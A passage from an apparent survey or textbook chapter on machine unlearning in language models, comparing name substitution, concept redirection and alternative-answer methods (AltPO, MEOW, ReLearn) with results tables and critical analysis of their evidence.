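Eldan and Russinovich divided the 3.1 million tokens of novels and commentary into blocks of 512 and set α to 5. In the last stage, they fine-tuned the baseline on the original blocks and the new labels with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and found that about 150 gradient steps were enough. They report about one GPU-hour of compute in the abstract but half an hour on four A100 GPUs in the introduction, which would be two GPU-hours. Either figure is tiny compared with the compute used for pretraining.

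Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with two Familiarity scores. For the first, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on random passages from the Harry Potter books and graded the model's completions. A completion counted if it contained details typical of the series that the prompt hadn't suggested, and it counted five times as much if the details were unique to the books. The second score used 30 prompts and added up the probability of every next token that they had marked by hand as specific to Harry Potter. The table also shows three standard benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and WinoGrande (deciding which of two people or things a sentence refers to).

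| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 0.657 |
| "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" | 22.4% | 21.9% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

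Most of the measured forgetting happened within 20 steps, with little drop in benchmark scores. Between steps 80 and 120, the first Familiarity score stayed the same while the benchmark scores kept slipping, so on that Familiarity score alone, Eldan and Russinovich could have stopped at step 80. They might have continued because the probability of "magic" (last row) reached zero only at the end. It had barely changed by step 20, when the first Familiarity score had already fallen by 86%.

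Predictions for some prompts changed even more slowly. After a sentence about a scar in the Defence Against the Dark Arts class, the baseline gave "forehead" a probability of practically 100%. After 120 steps, "forehead" was still at 19%, although "hand" had risen to 62%. The remaining 19% may not be a failure, since a model ignorant of the books would also give "forehead" some probability. Without a retain model, nobody can say what the right probability would be.

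Eldan and Russinovich ran one experiment that could have provided such a comparison. They added the books to the training data of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on synthetic text, and then applied their method. The unmodified Phi-1.5 would have been a rough retain model, but they report only that the results were qualitatively very similar to those for Llama-2. Independent testers later recovered more from the Llama-2 model than the scores suggest, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes removal as "harder than reported" in its subtitle.

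### What each ingredient contributes

Eldan and Russinovich also tested the two halves of the method separately. With the reinforced model alone, the completion-based Familiarity score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3" under any settings. This could mean a drop of 30% or a drop to 30% of the starting value. Even on the second reading, the lowest score would be 0.087, about twelve times the full method's score.

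Swapping names alone worked much better. With α set to zero, Eldan and Russinovich found settings that matched the full method's Familiarity score, but the model lost more general ability. ARC-Challenge fell to 0.40 and HellaSwag to 0.54, compared with 0.414 and 0.557 for the full method. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, at 0.61 against 0.657. WinoGrande tests whether a model can keep track of who is who, so labels with inconsistent names may be partly responsible, though the paper doesn't investigate this. Most of the forgetting seems to come from the name changes, and the reinforced model reduces the damage to general ability.

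### Averaging over many names

The Harry Potter dictionary replaces every peculiar name, which suits the removal of a whole fictional world. A person's request that a company remove their information poses a different problem, because a page about one person also contains facts about towns, employers and relatives. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, call this task targeted unlearning. One of their examples is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau in 1819. Unlearning should remove his birthplace from the model but keep the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein. A developer can aim for this by changing Wattenbach's name and keeping the town's.

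Liu and colleagues justify the name change with a causal model. Let *X* be the text so far, *Y* the next token, and *E* the facts about Wattenbach. In the real world *E* is (1819, Rantzau), but in an imaginary one it might be (1923, New York). The facts influence both what people write in *X* and what comes next in *Y*, so *E* is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. The ordinary probability of the next token includes this correlation:

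$$p(Y \mid X{=}x) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X{=}x, E{=}e)\; p(E{=}e \mid X{=}x)$$

If the text mentions that Wattenbach was born in 1819, the real set of facts becomes more probable, and so does "Rantzau". Liu and colleagues want the probability that would result if somebody set the text by intervention, written do(*X* = *x*). Judea Pearl's backdoor formula gives it as

$$p(Y \mid do(X{=}x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X{=}x, E{=}e)\; p(E{=}e)$$

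Only the last factor differs. The text no longer counts as evidence about the facts, so every possible set of facts keeps the weight it had before.

The baseline can supply only one term of this sum, the one for the real facts. Liu and colleagues estimate the others by borrowing other people's names, in three steps:

1. Replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" throughout the text with, for example, "Paul Marston".
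2. Tell the baseline to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record its probabilities for the next token. The instruction helps when the altered text contradicts what the model knows about the new person.
3. Move any probability on the name "Paul Marston" back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".

They repeat this with 20 names, average the results with equal weights, and train a copy of the model to match the average at every position on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. They describe the original method as the special case with one name and no third step.

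The third step keeps names in the loss and still deals with the problem of Harry introducing himself as Jon. Liu and colleagues show its value by removing it and using famous people as substitutes. When Donald Trump stood in for the actress Dany Robin, the trained model answered a question about Robin's birth name with Trump's.

Averaging over many substitute names instead spreads the probability across many answers. Suppose each of 20 names leads the baseline to put 80% on a different town. In the average, each town gets only 4%, so none stands out, and a reply such as "I don't know" can become the most likely one. Liu and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia pages, never on refusals, yet they report that their model answered over 90% of questions about the forgotten people by saying that the information was unavailable. Asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist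 and poet, the version trained with one substitute name invented a Swiss-Italian physician, while the version trained with 20 apologised and said it could find nobody of that name.

The procedure follows the derivation only loosely. The derivation assumes that the substitutes are real people, and Liu and colleagues give Alan Turing as an example, but the procedure uses random names generated by GPT-4 because lesser-known names worked better. The baseline has few or no facts about such people, so its predictions rest mostly on the name and the surrounding text. These predictions arguably imitate ignorance better than ones based on Turing's biography would, but they don't match the sum in the formula. The 20 names also range from Najaf Mansoor to Elsa Nordström. A retain model could legitimately predict from the name that Wilhelm Wattenbach was German, and averaging over such varied names weakens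 that prediction.

The causal model also assumes that earlier text influences later text and never the reverse. This assumption fails for a sentence like "Germany is the birth country of", where the writer probably chose the country because of the person named next. It seldom matters for Wikipedia, where most sentences begin with their subject, and Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting other documents in the same style. The documents don't have to be true, since models trained on fictitious biographies forgot almost as well as models trained on the real pages. Using fictitious biographies would let a developer avoid processing the personal information again.

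### How much the revision helped

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 people whose Wikipedia pages average fewer than 2,000 views a month, but about whom Llama-2-7B-chat could answer at least four questions correctly. They scored forgetting out of 100, based on how much the reply's wording overlaps with the true answer and whether GPT-4 judges that the reply leaks any of it. The table gives this score for two people forgotten at a time, and the result under an attack that adds specially optimised vectors to the question. The last column comes from a comparison of GPT-4 and Llama-3 as graders.

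| Version | Forgetting | Under attack | Replies admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, re-implemented | 76 | 75 | 49% |
| Revised, one name | 87 | 73 | 82% |
| Revised, 20 names | 86 | 76 | 84% |

Both revised versions did clearly better on ordinary questions. The attack removed almost all of their advantage, which suggests that better labels had changed the model's usual answers more than its underlying knowledge. The first row also tests only part of the Harry Potter method. Liu and colleagues re-implemented the name changes but left out the reinforced model, on the grounds that the names contribute most. According to the original ablation, that is true of forgetting, but the reinforced model also protected general ability. The comparison therefore can't show whether the revision beats the complete original.

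The version of the method used on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, replaces book titles as well as people's names. A title can contain information that a model could fairly use without having seen the book, so *Shale Stories* became *Slate Tales*, which keeps the hint about rock. This version also trains on the tokens inside names, which the original method skips. A model that has never seen the book shouldn't readily complete "Shale" with "Stories", so the training target after "Shale" comes from what the baseline model predicts after "Slate".

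The two revised versions had the best Forget Quality on the 10% split, while the re-implemented original stayed below 0.05. But here, using one replacement name came closer to the retain model than using 20. The retain model concentrates its probability on particular answers even for authors it has never seen, whereas averaging over many names spreads it out. A developer would therefore use many names to get fewer invented answers, or a single name to match the retain model most closely. A single name is better by the definition of unlearning, even though many names give users more honest replies.

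*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) gets a similar contrast by perturbing the input so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then comparing the resulting predictions with the normal ones. The words that name the subject are the most sensitive to perturbation. The model then trains on a target made by subtracting logits. This combines the two ideas behind the Harry Potter method without a dictionary or a reinforced model.

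### Redirecting the concept

All these methods train the model on sentences, one label at a time. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces Rank-One Concept Redirection, which instead changes how the model represents a name, without any training. It makes the model process "Stephen King" as if it were "Donald Trump".

The method relies on earlier findings about how language models recall facts. A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, *h*, for every token by adding to its values. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, collects information from other tokens, and in the early layers it gathers the information that identifies a person at the last token of the name. The second, a small network, then adds facts about that person. In its final step, this network multiplies a pattern of activity *k* by a matrix *W*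 to get an output *v*, which the layer adds to *h*.

Ye and colleagues first average *k* over five sentences that mention King, which gives *k*<sub>f</sub>, with output *v*<sub>f</sub>. They also average *h* over sentences that mention King and sentences that mention Trump, giving *h*<sub>f</sub> and *h*<sub>t</sub>. The output they want for King is

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

Since the layer adds its output to *h*, the extra difference carries King's representation to Trump's. It remains to change *W* so that *k*<sub>f</sub> produces *v*<sub>r</sub> while other inputs produce the same outputs as before. To protect the other inputs, Ye and colleagues record the activity patterns from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and allow the change to act only in directions that those patterns don't use. If *P* is the projection onto the unused directions, their solution simplifies to

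$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_r - v_f)\,(P k_f)^{\top}}{1 + s}, \qquad s = \lVert P k_f \rVert^2$$

With the new matrix, King's output moves a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the way to its target. If *s* is 9, it moves 90% of the way. A protected pattern has no component in the unused directions, so its output doesn't move. The more King's pattern resembles the protected ones, the smaller *s* is and the less King's output moves.

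The Wikipedia patterns need to be collected only once per model. After that, one redirection took 21 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with up to 40 minutes for the training methods that Ye and colleagues tested. They applied redirection to 200 famous people in Llama-3-8B. The probability of the correct answer to simple questions about the target fell from 46% to 13%, while for unrelated questions it fell only from 59% to 57%. On multiple-choice questions about the target, the drop was smaller, from 71% to 54%.

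The model's answers follow the redirection literally. Asked for King's first published novel, the model named *The Art of the Deal*. Asked where King's family settled when he was 11, it answered Queens and added that King was "later known as Donald Trump". With Tim Cook as the target, it described a "Stephen Cook" who runs Apple and has never published a novel. Ye and colleagues consider such answers natural and a sign of deep conceptual change. The answers are fluent, but a reader who knows either man would see at once that somebody had altered the model.

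Redirection also resembles the renaming that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. The edit changes one matrix and leaves the facts about King in the rest of the model. It takes effect when the model processes his name, so it may not affect a question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?", which doesn't name him. Unlike swapping two embeddings, though, it works in only one direction, so typing "Donald Trump" doesn't retrieve the facts about King.

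The two approaches need different kinds of substitute. Ye and colleagues compared Trump, Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and the obscure Augustin Chaho, and found that forgetting improved almost strictly with the substitute's fame. Liu and colleagues found that little-known names worked better. This is probably because redirection suppresses facts about King with a strong set of rival facts, as Ye and colleagues suggest, while Liu and colleagues want predictions that contain as few facts as possible. Redirecting to Trump gives a counterfactual training target, while substituting Paul Marston gives one closer to generic.

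A redirection target needn't be a person. Using *Minecraft* worked fairly well, though the model then called King a physicist. Ye and colleagues also tried random noise, which made the model forget slightly less, and a vector optimised to produce refusals, which did best on direct questions but varied more across question types. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a related family of methods fine-tunes a model to move its internal representations of the forget set towards a target, usually a fixed random vector. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) moves the representation of the person to be forgotten towards those of entities the model doesn't know, a target closer to real ignorance.

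## Who writes the plausible alternative answers, and what makes a good set?

Swapping names works on running text, where the model's own predictions become the labels. Many forget sets instead consist of questions and answers, and for these a developer can have a language model write a complete new answer to each question. AltPO, introduced by Mekala, Dorna and colleagues in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, generates the new answers with the same model it trains to forget. It gives the model the question and the true answer and prompts it for another version "with some alternate plausible facts that change answer details". Training then raises the probability of the new versions relative to that of the true answer.

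One question in TOFU asks what the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do for a living. The model wrote five alternatives:

| Version | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Civil engineer | Unemployed |
| Alternative 1 | Florist | Renowned chef |
| Alternative 2 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| Alternative 3 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| Alternative 4 | Dentist | Financial adviser |
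| Alternative 5 | Audiologist | Veterinarian |

The model draws each token at random according to its probability, so the alternatives usually differ, but duplicates such as alternatives 2 and 3 can still occur. Mekala and colleagues also tried putting worked examples in the prompt, but dropped the examples because they biased the alternatives.

They had the model itself write the alternative answers because they expected its inventions to resemble the retain model's answers, and they wanted answers that fit the question. When they used the same kind of loss with stock replies such as "I don't know", Forget Quality on TOFU's 10% split was 0.37, compared with 0.74 for AltPO, and Model Utility was 0.59, compared with 0.62. They attribute the lower scores to stock replies being far from anything the model would otherwise write, so training has to change the weights more. Both Forget Quality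 scores pass the 0.05 threshold, so the comparison supports using relevant answers but doesn't rule out stock ones.

### Can the writer leak the truth?

A model that follows instructions poorly may repeat part of the true answer in its alternatives, and training would then reinforce the fact it was meant to remove. Another TOFU question asks how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work. In two of the five alternatives, his father is a painter and his mother an author, and another describes his style as a mixture of a painter's and an author's. The fifth is instead about his birth in Dhaka and upbringing in Mumbai. Alternatives invented independently would seldom agree so closely, so some of these details may come from the true answer in the prompt or from the model's earlier training. The agreement doesn't prove this, because two of the alternatives for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's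 parents agreed on a false answer.

Mekala and colleagues suggest having the alternatives written by a different model or by an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it learned the forget set. They tested this with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on TOFU. With five alternatives per question, Forget Quality was 0.71, compared with 0.74 when the model being unlearned wrote its own. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because AltPO's score on this split had a standard deviation of 0.10 across three random seeds.

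The choice of writer mattered much more with only one alternative per question. Forget Quality was 0.44 with the base model's answers and 0.06 with the fine-tuned model's own. Perhaps the fine-tuned model's invented answers stay closer to the truth, and one isn't enough to move the model away from it. Mekala and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but a developer who can use only one alternative per question would do better with one from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the facts.

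A model that wasn't trained on text about the subject is easy to find for TOFU, because the authors in its questions are invented. It is harder to find one for a question about Stephen King's birthplace, because any model able to write a good alternative was probably trained on text about him. Even a model with no knowledge of the subject can copy from the true answer in its prompt. If the model belongs to another company, the developer must also send that company the personal information that somebody has asked to have erased.

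### How many alternatives?

Mekala and colleagues varied the number of alternatives on the 10% split. In the table, self-confidence is the probability the model assigns to its replies to the forget questions. The gap column shows the approximate distance between the unlearned model's Truth Ratio curve and the retain model's, calculated from Forget Quality given 400 questions.

| Alternatives per question | Forget Quality | Gap between curves | Self-confidence |
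|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | 0 | 0.89 |

Five alternatives did best, and Model Utility stayed at 0.62 or 0.63 throughout. The differences are smaller than one might guess from the p-values, but the improvement from two alternatives to five is still substantial.

The drop at ten may come from the training schedule. To keep the amount of computation constant, Mekala and colleagues divided ten passes through the forget set by the number of alternatives, so five alternatives got two passes each and ten would have got one. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rises gradually during the first pass. With ten alternatives it would have reached its full value only as training ended, so the model may have had too little training on each answer.

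Ten answers may also spread the probability too widely. The retain model's self-confidence in its wrong guesses is fairly high, at 0.89, and every added alternative moved the trained model further from that figure. But Forget Quality kept rising up to five alternatives while self-confidence fell, so the spread can't be the whole explanation. Chance could also account for part of the drop. Giving every alternative the same number of passes would help separate these causes, but would require more training.

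Liu and colleagues, by contrast, did better on this split with one substitute name than with 20. They trained on averaged probabilities, whereas AltPO trains on complete sampled answers and also lowers the probability of the true answer, so the best number of substitutes for one method is weak evidence about the best number for the other.

Mekala and colleagues consider low self-confidence desirable even though the retain model doesn't have it. A developer could then filter out low-confidence replies and avoid publishing invented facts. But with five alternatives, the model still assigned its replies a probability of 0.78. A filter strict enough to remove them might also remove many correct answers to other questions.

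### Selecting among false answers

AltPO trains on whatever the writer produces. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MEOW*, add a selection step. They ask GPT-4 for several answers that do not match the true one, which they call inverted facts, and then score each by how readily the original model reproduces it. To get the score, they cut the false answer off at a series of points, let the model continue from each, and measure how many words of the continuation match the rest of the answer:

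$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \text{overlap}(\text{continuation}_i,\ \text{rest of answer}_i)$$

where *S* is the number of cuts. They keep either the highest-scoring answers or the lowest-scoring ones. The highest worked better for Llama-2 and the lowest for Phi-1.5, which they think may reflect how strongly each model had memorised the data.

On the 5% split, selection gave Llama-2 a Forget Quality of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the same number of inverted facts chosen at random. On the 10% split, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. All four easily pass the threshold, so random choice was good enough by that standard.

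Gu and colleagues also tried two other measures of memorisation on the 5% split, and the results cast some doubt on the benefit. One gave 0.71, the same as random choice, and the other gave 0.55. With 200 questions, scores of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.55 correspond to gaps of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 between the curves, so each drop in score amounts to about two questions. Differences that small could easily come from something other than the selection rule.

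Gu and colleagues also compared one to seven inverted facts per question and found no number that was best everywhere. They settled on two, three and six for Llama-2 on the 1%, 5% and 10% splits. Model Utility fell steadily as the number rose, unlike in the AltPO experiment, probably because AltPO also trains on the retain set and their method uses no retain data. A developer without retain data can therefore use their method, but it lowered Llama-2's utility from 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54.

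Gu and colleagues deliberately make the inverted facts contradict one another. They borrow the idea of information overload, in which too many competing facts interfere with a person's understanding and decisions, and expect a model trained on several incompatible answers to become uncertain and stop giving the original one. But their sample output doesn't look uncertain. When asked whether the invented author Moshe Ben-David has written any non-fiction, the unlearned model answered that he is exclusively a playwright and has never attempted it. The retain model's answer credited him with a non-fiction work. One reply doesn't show how the underlying probabilities changed, but it does show that a model trained on contradictory data can still answer without hesitation.

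### Vague answers, reasons and whole passages

A false answer can itself cause harm, for example if it contains an invented email address that belongs to a real person. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using deliberately vague answers. One of its questions asks how fans can contact a woman called Priya Gupta, and the original answer is her email address. The replacement says that fans can use conventional electronic communication channels, which withholds the address but still reveals that she can be contacted electronically.

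They use DeepSeek-V3, an outside model, to write the data. It first produces four kinds of variation on each question:

- a simple rewording, such as "Can you tell me" for "What is"
- the same question set in a particular situation
- a version with noise in the wording
- a version with a different logic, such as asking for the parts of an email address instead of the whole

These variations are meant to stop the model from learning the new answer for only one phrasing. For each variation, the writer produces an answer that must fit the question without repeating the original sensitive content or introducing any more. A language model then checks the answer step by step against a list of safety criteria, and the writer replaces any answer that fails. Xu and colleagues also split the answers into sentence beginnings and endings, so that the model learns to complete statements as well as answer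 questions. They mix in an equal amount of ordinary question-answer data to protect the model's other abilities.

A reply counts as forgotten if it contains less than 30% of the key names and details in the true answer, or if it contradicts that answer. By this measure, the trained Llama-2 model forgot 81% of the tested material on TOFU's 10% split and retained 98% of what it should keep. On the privacy part of KnowUnDo, a benchmark of sensitive questions written by GPT-4, it forgot 88% and retained 74%. The strongest version of Negative Preference Optimization tested, which only makes the old answer less likely, forgot at least 99% on both benchmarks but retained just 54% on TOFU and 45% on KnowUnDo.

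The measure suits vague answers particularly well because a reply with few names is unlikely to contain 30% of the right ones. Unlike TOFU's Truth Ratio, it doesn't show how probable the original answer still is. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's usual replies changed and that most other knowledge survived, but weaker evidence about how much of the targeted knowledge remained in the model. Preparing the data carefully also takes time and computation. For KnowUnDo alone, the pipeline processed about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens, and took four hours including training.

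Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli (2024), in *UnStar*, instead give each false answer a supporting reason and call the result an anti-sample, the counterpart of an ordinary training sample. For instance, a false birthplace for Stephen King might come with an explanation of why his parents were living there. In the 2025 journal version, they conclude that anti-samples are an efficient and targeted way to unlearn. A reason may make the new answer more coherent, but it also adds false facts that could clash with those in other samples.

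For the famous people in RWKU, Jin and colleagues have the original model write whole counterfactual passages, then use these as the preferred text over its usual descriptions. A single passage about King could change his birthplace, family and education. Because the model writes each passage separately, the next may give different versions of all three.

### When the false facts contradict one another

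Ye and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on counterfactual training, call such contradictions knowledge conflict. An explicit conflict is a pair of claims implied by the training passages that cannot both be true, as when one passage says that King was born in Beijing and another says Tokyo. In an implicit conflict, the full set of claims violates some background constraint, such as the rules of kinship, even if no two claims directly contradict each other. For example, if the writer changes King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another, each change may look reasonable, but together they can produce an impossible family. Implicit conflicts are much harder to detect because they may involve several passages.

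To find out how contradictions affect training, Ye and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient for a passage is a list of numbers that determines how training on that passage alone would change each parameter. They measured the agreement between two gradients, *g* and *g*′, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g' \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are directly opposed. If a model had only two parameters, and two passages gave the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1), their similarity would be −0.71. The gradients would sum to (1, 2), so most of the change to the first parameter would cancel out.

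Ye and colleagues took equal numbers of true and counterfactual passages about a person and computed their gradients in Llama-3-8B. Fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages had opposed gradients, compared with nearly half of the counterfactual pairs. The similarities between counterfactual gradients clustered around zero, though, so the typical pair was closer to unrelated than to directly opposed, and the passages mostly failed to reinforce one another rather than cancelling out.

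The true passages may also look more consistent than they are. Newly added adapter parameters give no meaningful gradients, so Ye and colleagues first trained them for 100 steps on separate counterfactual passages. True passages would all tend to reverse that training, which could give their gradients a shared direction.

### Writing one consistent false life

To remove the conflicts, Ye and colleagues fix the false facts before anyone writes a passage. Their pipeline has three stages:

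1. Extract the person's checkable attributes from a biography, such as birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships.
2. Have a language model replace the values under logical constraints, so that a birthplace of Beijing goes with China as the country.
3. Have the model write 500 varied passages from this false profile, and check each by searching for the expected values. Discard and rewrite any passage that doesn't match.

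The mean similarity between gradients rose to 0.694, and pairs of opposed gradients almost disappeared. Consistency is probably only part of the cause, because 500 passages based on one short profile also repeat the same facts, which would make their gradients similar anyway.

Ye and colleagues then mixed consistent passages with the original unconstrained ones in different proportions and trained Llama-3 on each mixture. In the table, a lower forget accuracy means the model answers fewer questions about the person correctly. TriviaQA is a general test of reading and factual knowledge.

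| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 |

Forget accuracy stayed near 0.5 until no unconstrained passages remained, then fell to 0.376. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting samples spoils the unlearning, and that diluting them isn't enough.

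Retain accuracy is nearly the same in the first and last rows, which they take as a sign that the stronger forgetting did no extra damage. But it is almost seven points lower in the last row than with the 90% mixture, and the TriviaQA score fell from 0.475 with no consistent passages to 0.441 with only consistent ones. The model trained on the consistent set therefore forgot more, but it also lost some other knowledge. The original model's retain accuracy was 0.92, far above every row in the table. Each result also comes from a single random seed, which is weak evidence for such a sharp threshold.

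The last step may have removed true facts rather than contradictions. The search in the third stage also catches passages that still contain a true birthplace or school, but nobody checked the unconstrained passages for these. If some of them leaked true facts, even a tenth of the training set could have kept reinforcing the knowledge that the rest was replacing. The experiment can't distinguish this from the effect of contradictions. A useful control would be passages that contradict one another but contain no true facts.

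AltPO gives another reason for doubt, because its alternatives contradict one another by design. In a separate comparison, Ye and colleagues applied it to the same model and benchmark and measured a forget accuracy of 0.281, lower than the consistent passages achieved. This shows that a method can make a model forget thoroughly despite contradictions, but not that contradictions are harmless, since AltPO also uses a different loss and trains on answers instead of passages.

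Training on five incompatible answers leaves the model's probability spread over several possibilities, while training on 500 passages about one false life tends to concentrate it on that life. For a developer worried about misinformation, a firmly learned false biography could be worse than a vague or hesitant answer. One compromise would be to write several false profiles, each internally consistent, much as *The Geometry of Ignorance* does with its tables of substitute names. Ye and colleagues used a single profile per person, so their results don't show whether a model could learn several without the same trouble.

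Making the answers consistent also takes more work than suppressing an answer or training a refusal. Those methods need no invented facts, whereas the pipeline needs a language model to extract, alter, write and rewrite them. The pipeline also works from a list of attributes, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge is hard to extend to open-ended text with causal links and several steps of reasoning. A celebrity's birthplace and schooling fit into such a list, but the plot of a novel doesn't, because changing one event may require changing everything that follows from it.

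## Is it enough to train on the new answer, or must the old one be pushed down?

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, Llama-3 forgot more when trained with AltPO than when trained on 500 passages about one consistent false life, even though AltPO's alternatives contradict one another. The reason may be AltPO's loss, which lowers the probability of the true answer while raising that of the invented ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on false text only raises the probability of that text.

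### The two losses

Take a question *q* with a true answer *y* and an alternative *a*. Ordinary likelihood training minimises

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid q) \;-\; w \log p_\theta(y_r \mid q_r)$$

where *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the model in training. The last part is the retain term: *q*<sub>r</sub> and *y*<sub>r</sub> are a question and correct answer from the retain set, and *w* sets how much they count. If there are several alternatives, the first part is an average over them. The true answer *y* doesn't appear in this loss at all. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

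AltPO uses a preference loss, which compares the two answers with each other and with a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning:

$$L_{\text{preference}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid q)}{p_0(y \mid q)}\right) - w\log p_\theta(y_r \mid q_r)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the frozen copy. The two fractions measure how much the probabilities of the alternative and the true answer have changed since training began. The loss falls if the alternative becomes more likely or the true answer becomes less likely. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant β controls how soon the loss levels off. The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization, which developers commonly use to train chat models on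 people's choices between pairs of replies.

Suppose the question is what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living, the true answer is "civil engineer", and the only alternative is "florist". The table treats each profession as a single choice, uses invented probabilities with β = 0.1, and leaves out the retain term.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Florist" | 1% | 60% | 60% |
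| "Civil engineer" | 90% | 36% | 2% |
| All other professions | 9% | 4% | 38% |
| Likelihood loss | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Preference loss | 13.9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

A user who always gets the most likely answer would see "florist" in both outcomes. But if a retain model would give "civil engineer" 2%, as in outcome B, then outcome A leaves the old answer 18 times more likely than it should be. The likelihood loss is the same for both outcomes, so training on it doesn't favor B, whereas the preference loss is lower for B.

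Longer likelihood training could raise "florist" to 99%, leaving at most 1% for "civil engineer". But "civil engineer" could still be far more likely than every other profession except "florist". Its lead over them would probably shrink, because training a softmax toward one option tends to reduce likelier alternatives by a larger factor than less likely ones, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the lead disappears. That lead can affect TOFU's Truth Ratio, which compares the true answer with false variants that may never have appeared in training. If training cut the probabilities of the true answer and those variants by the same factor, the Truth Ratio wouldn't change.

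The simplest way to push the old answer down would be to add log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *q*) to the likelihood loss. The resulting loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the old answer's probability approaches zero, and the push on the answer's log-probability never weakens. In the preference loss, the same push has a strength of 2(1 − σ), where σ is the value of the logistic function in the formula. This strength starts at 1, is still 0.75 in outcome A, and falls to about 0.01 once the difference between the two logarithms reaches 50. A true answer of 20 tokens would reach that point when each token had become about 12 times less likely, even if the alternative had become no more likely.

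### What happened when the downward push was missing

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* compares these losses on TOFU's 10% split, using Llama-2-7B and five alternative answers per question. The gap column again gives the approximate distance from the retain model's Truth Ratio curve.

| Training on the forget set | Forget Quality | Gap between curves | Model Utility |
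|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Alternatives only, likelihood | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Alternatives only, preference form | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Alternatives up, truth down, likelihood | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Alternatives up, truth down, preference (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Training only on the alternative answers closed less than a quarter of the original gap, whichever loss Mekala and colleagues used. Also pushing down the old answer closed about three quarters of it with the likelihood loss and 85% with the preference loss (AltPO). Both of these versions pass the 0.05 threshold, so Forget Quality alone gives only a modest reason to prefer AltPO. Their replies to forgotten questions differ much more. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, found just under half of the replies sensible and consistent with the question when training subtracted the old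 answer's likelihood loss, compared with about 87% for AltPO. This fits how the two methods work, since AltPO's push against the old answer fades during training and the subtracted loss's push never weakens.

Mekala and colleagues write that the likelihood version that trains only on alternative answers "closely matches" the Harry Potter method. That is fair as a description of the loss, because Eldan and Russinovich also trained on replacement labels with no separate term for the original token. They lowered the logit of "Ron" when choosing a label, but once "the" is the label, the loss doesn't specify how low "Ron" should go.

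The training data are much less alike. The Harry Potter labels are single tokens spread through 3.1 million tokens of running text, and many must be the word the model would have predicted anyway. The ablation uses 2,000 complete answers to 400 questions, so we can't infer from its very low score how the full Harry Potter method would do on TOFU. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that by re-implementing the name changes, and their version also stayed below 0.05 on this split.

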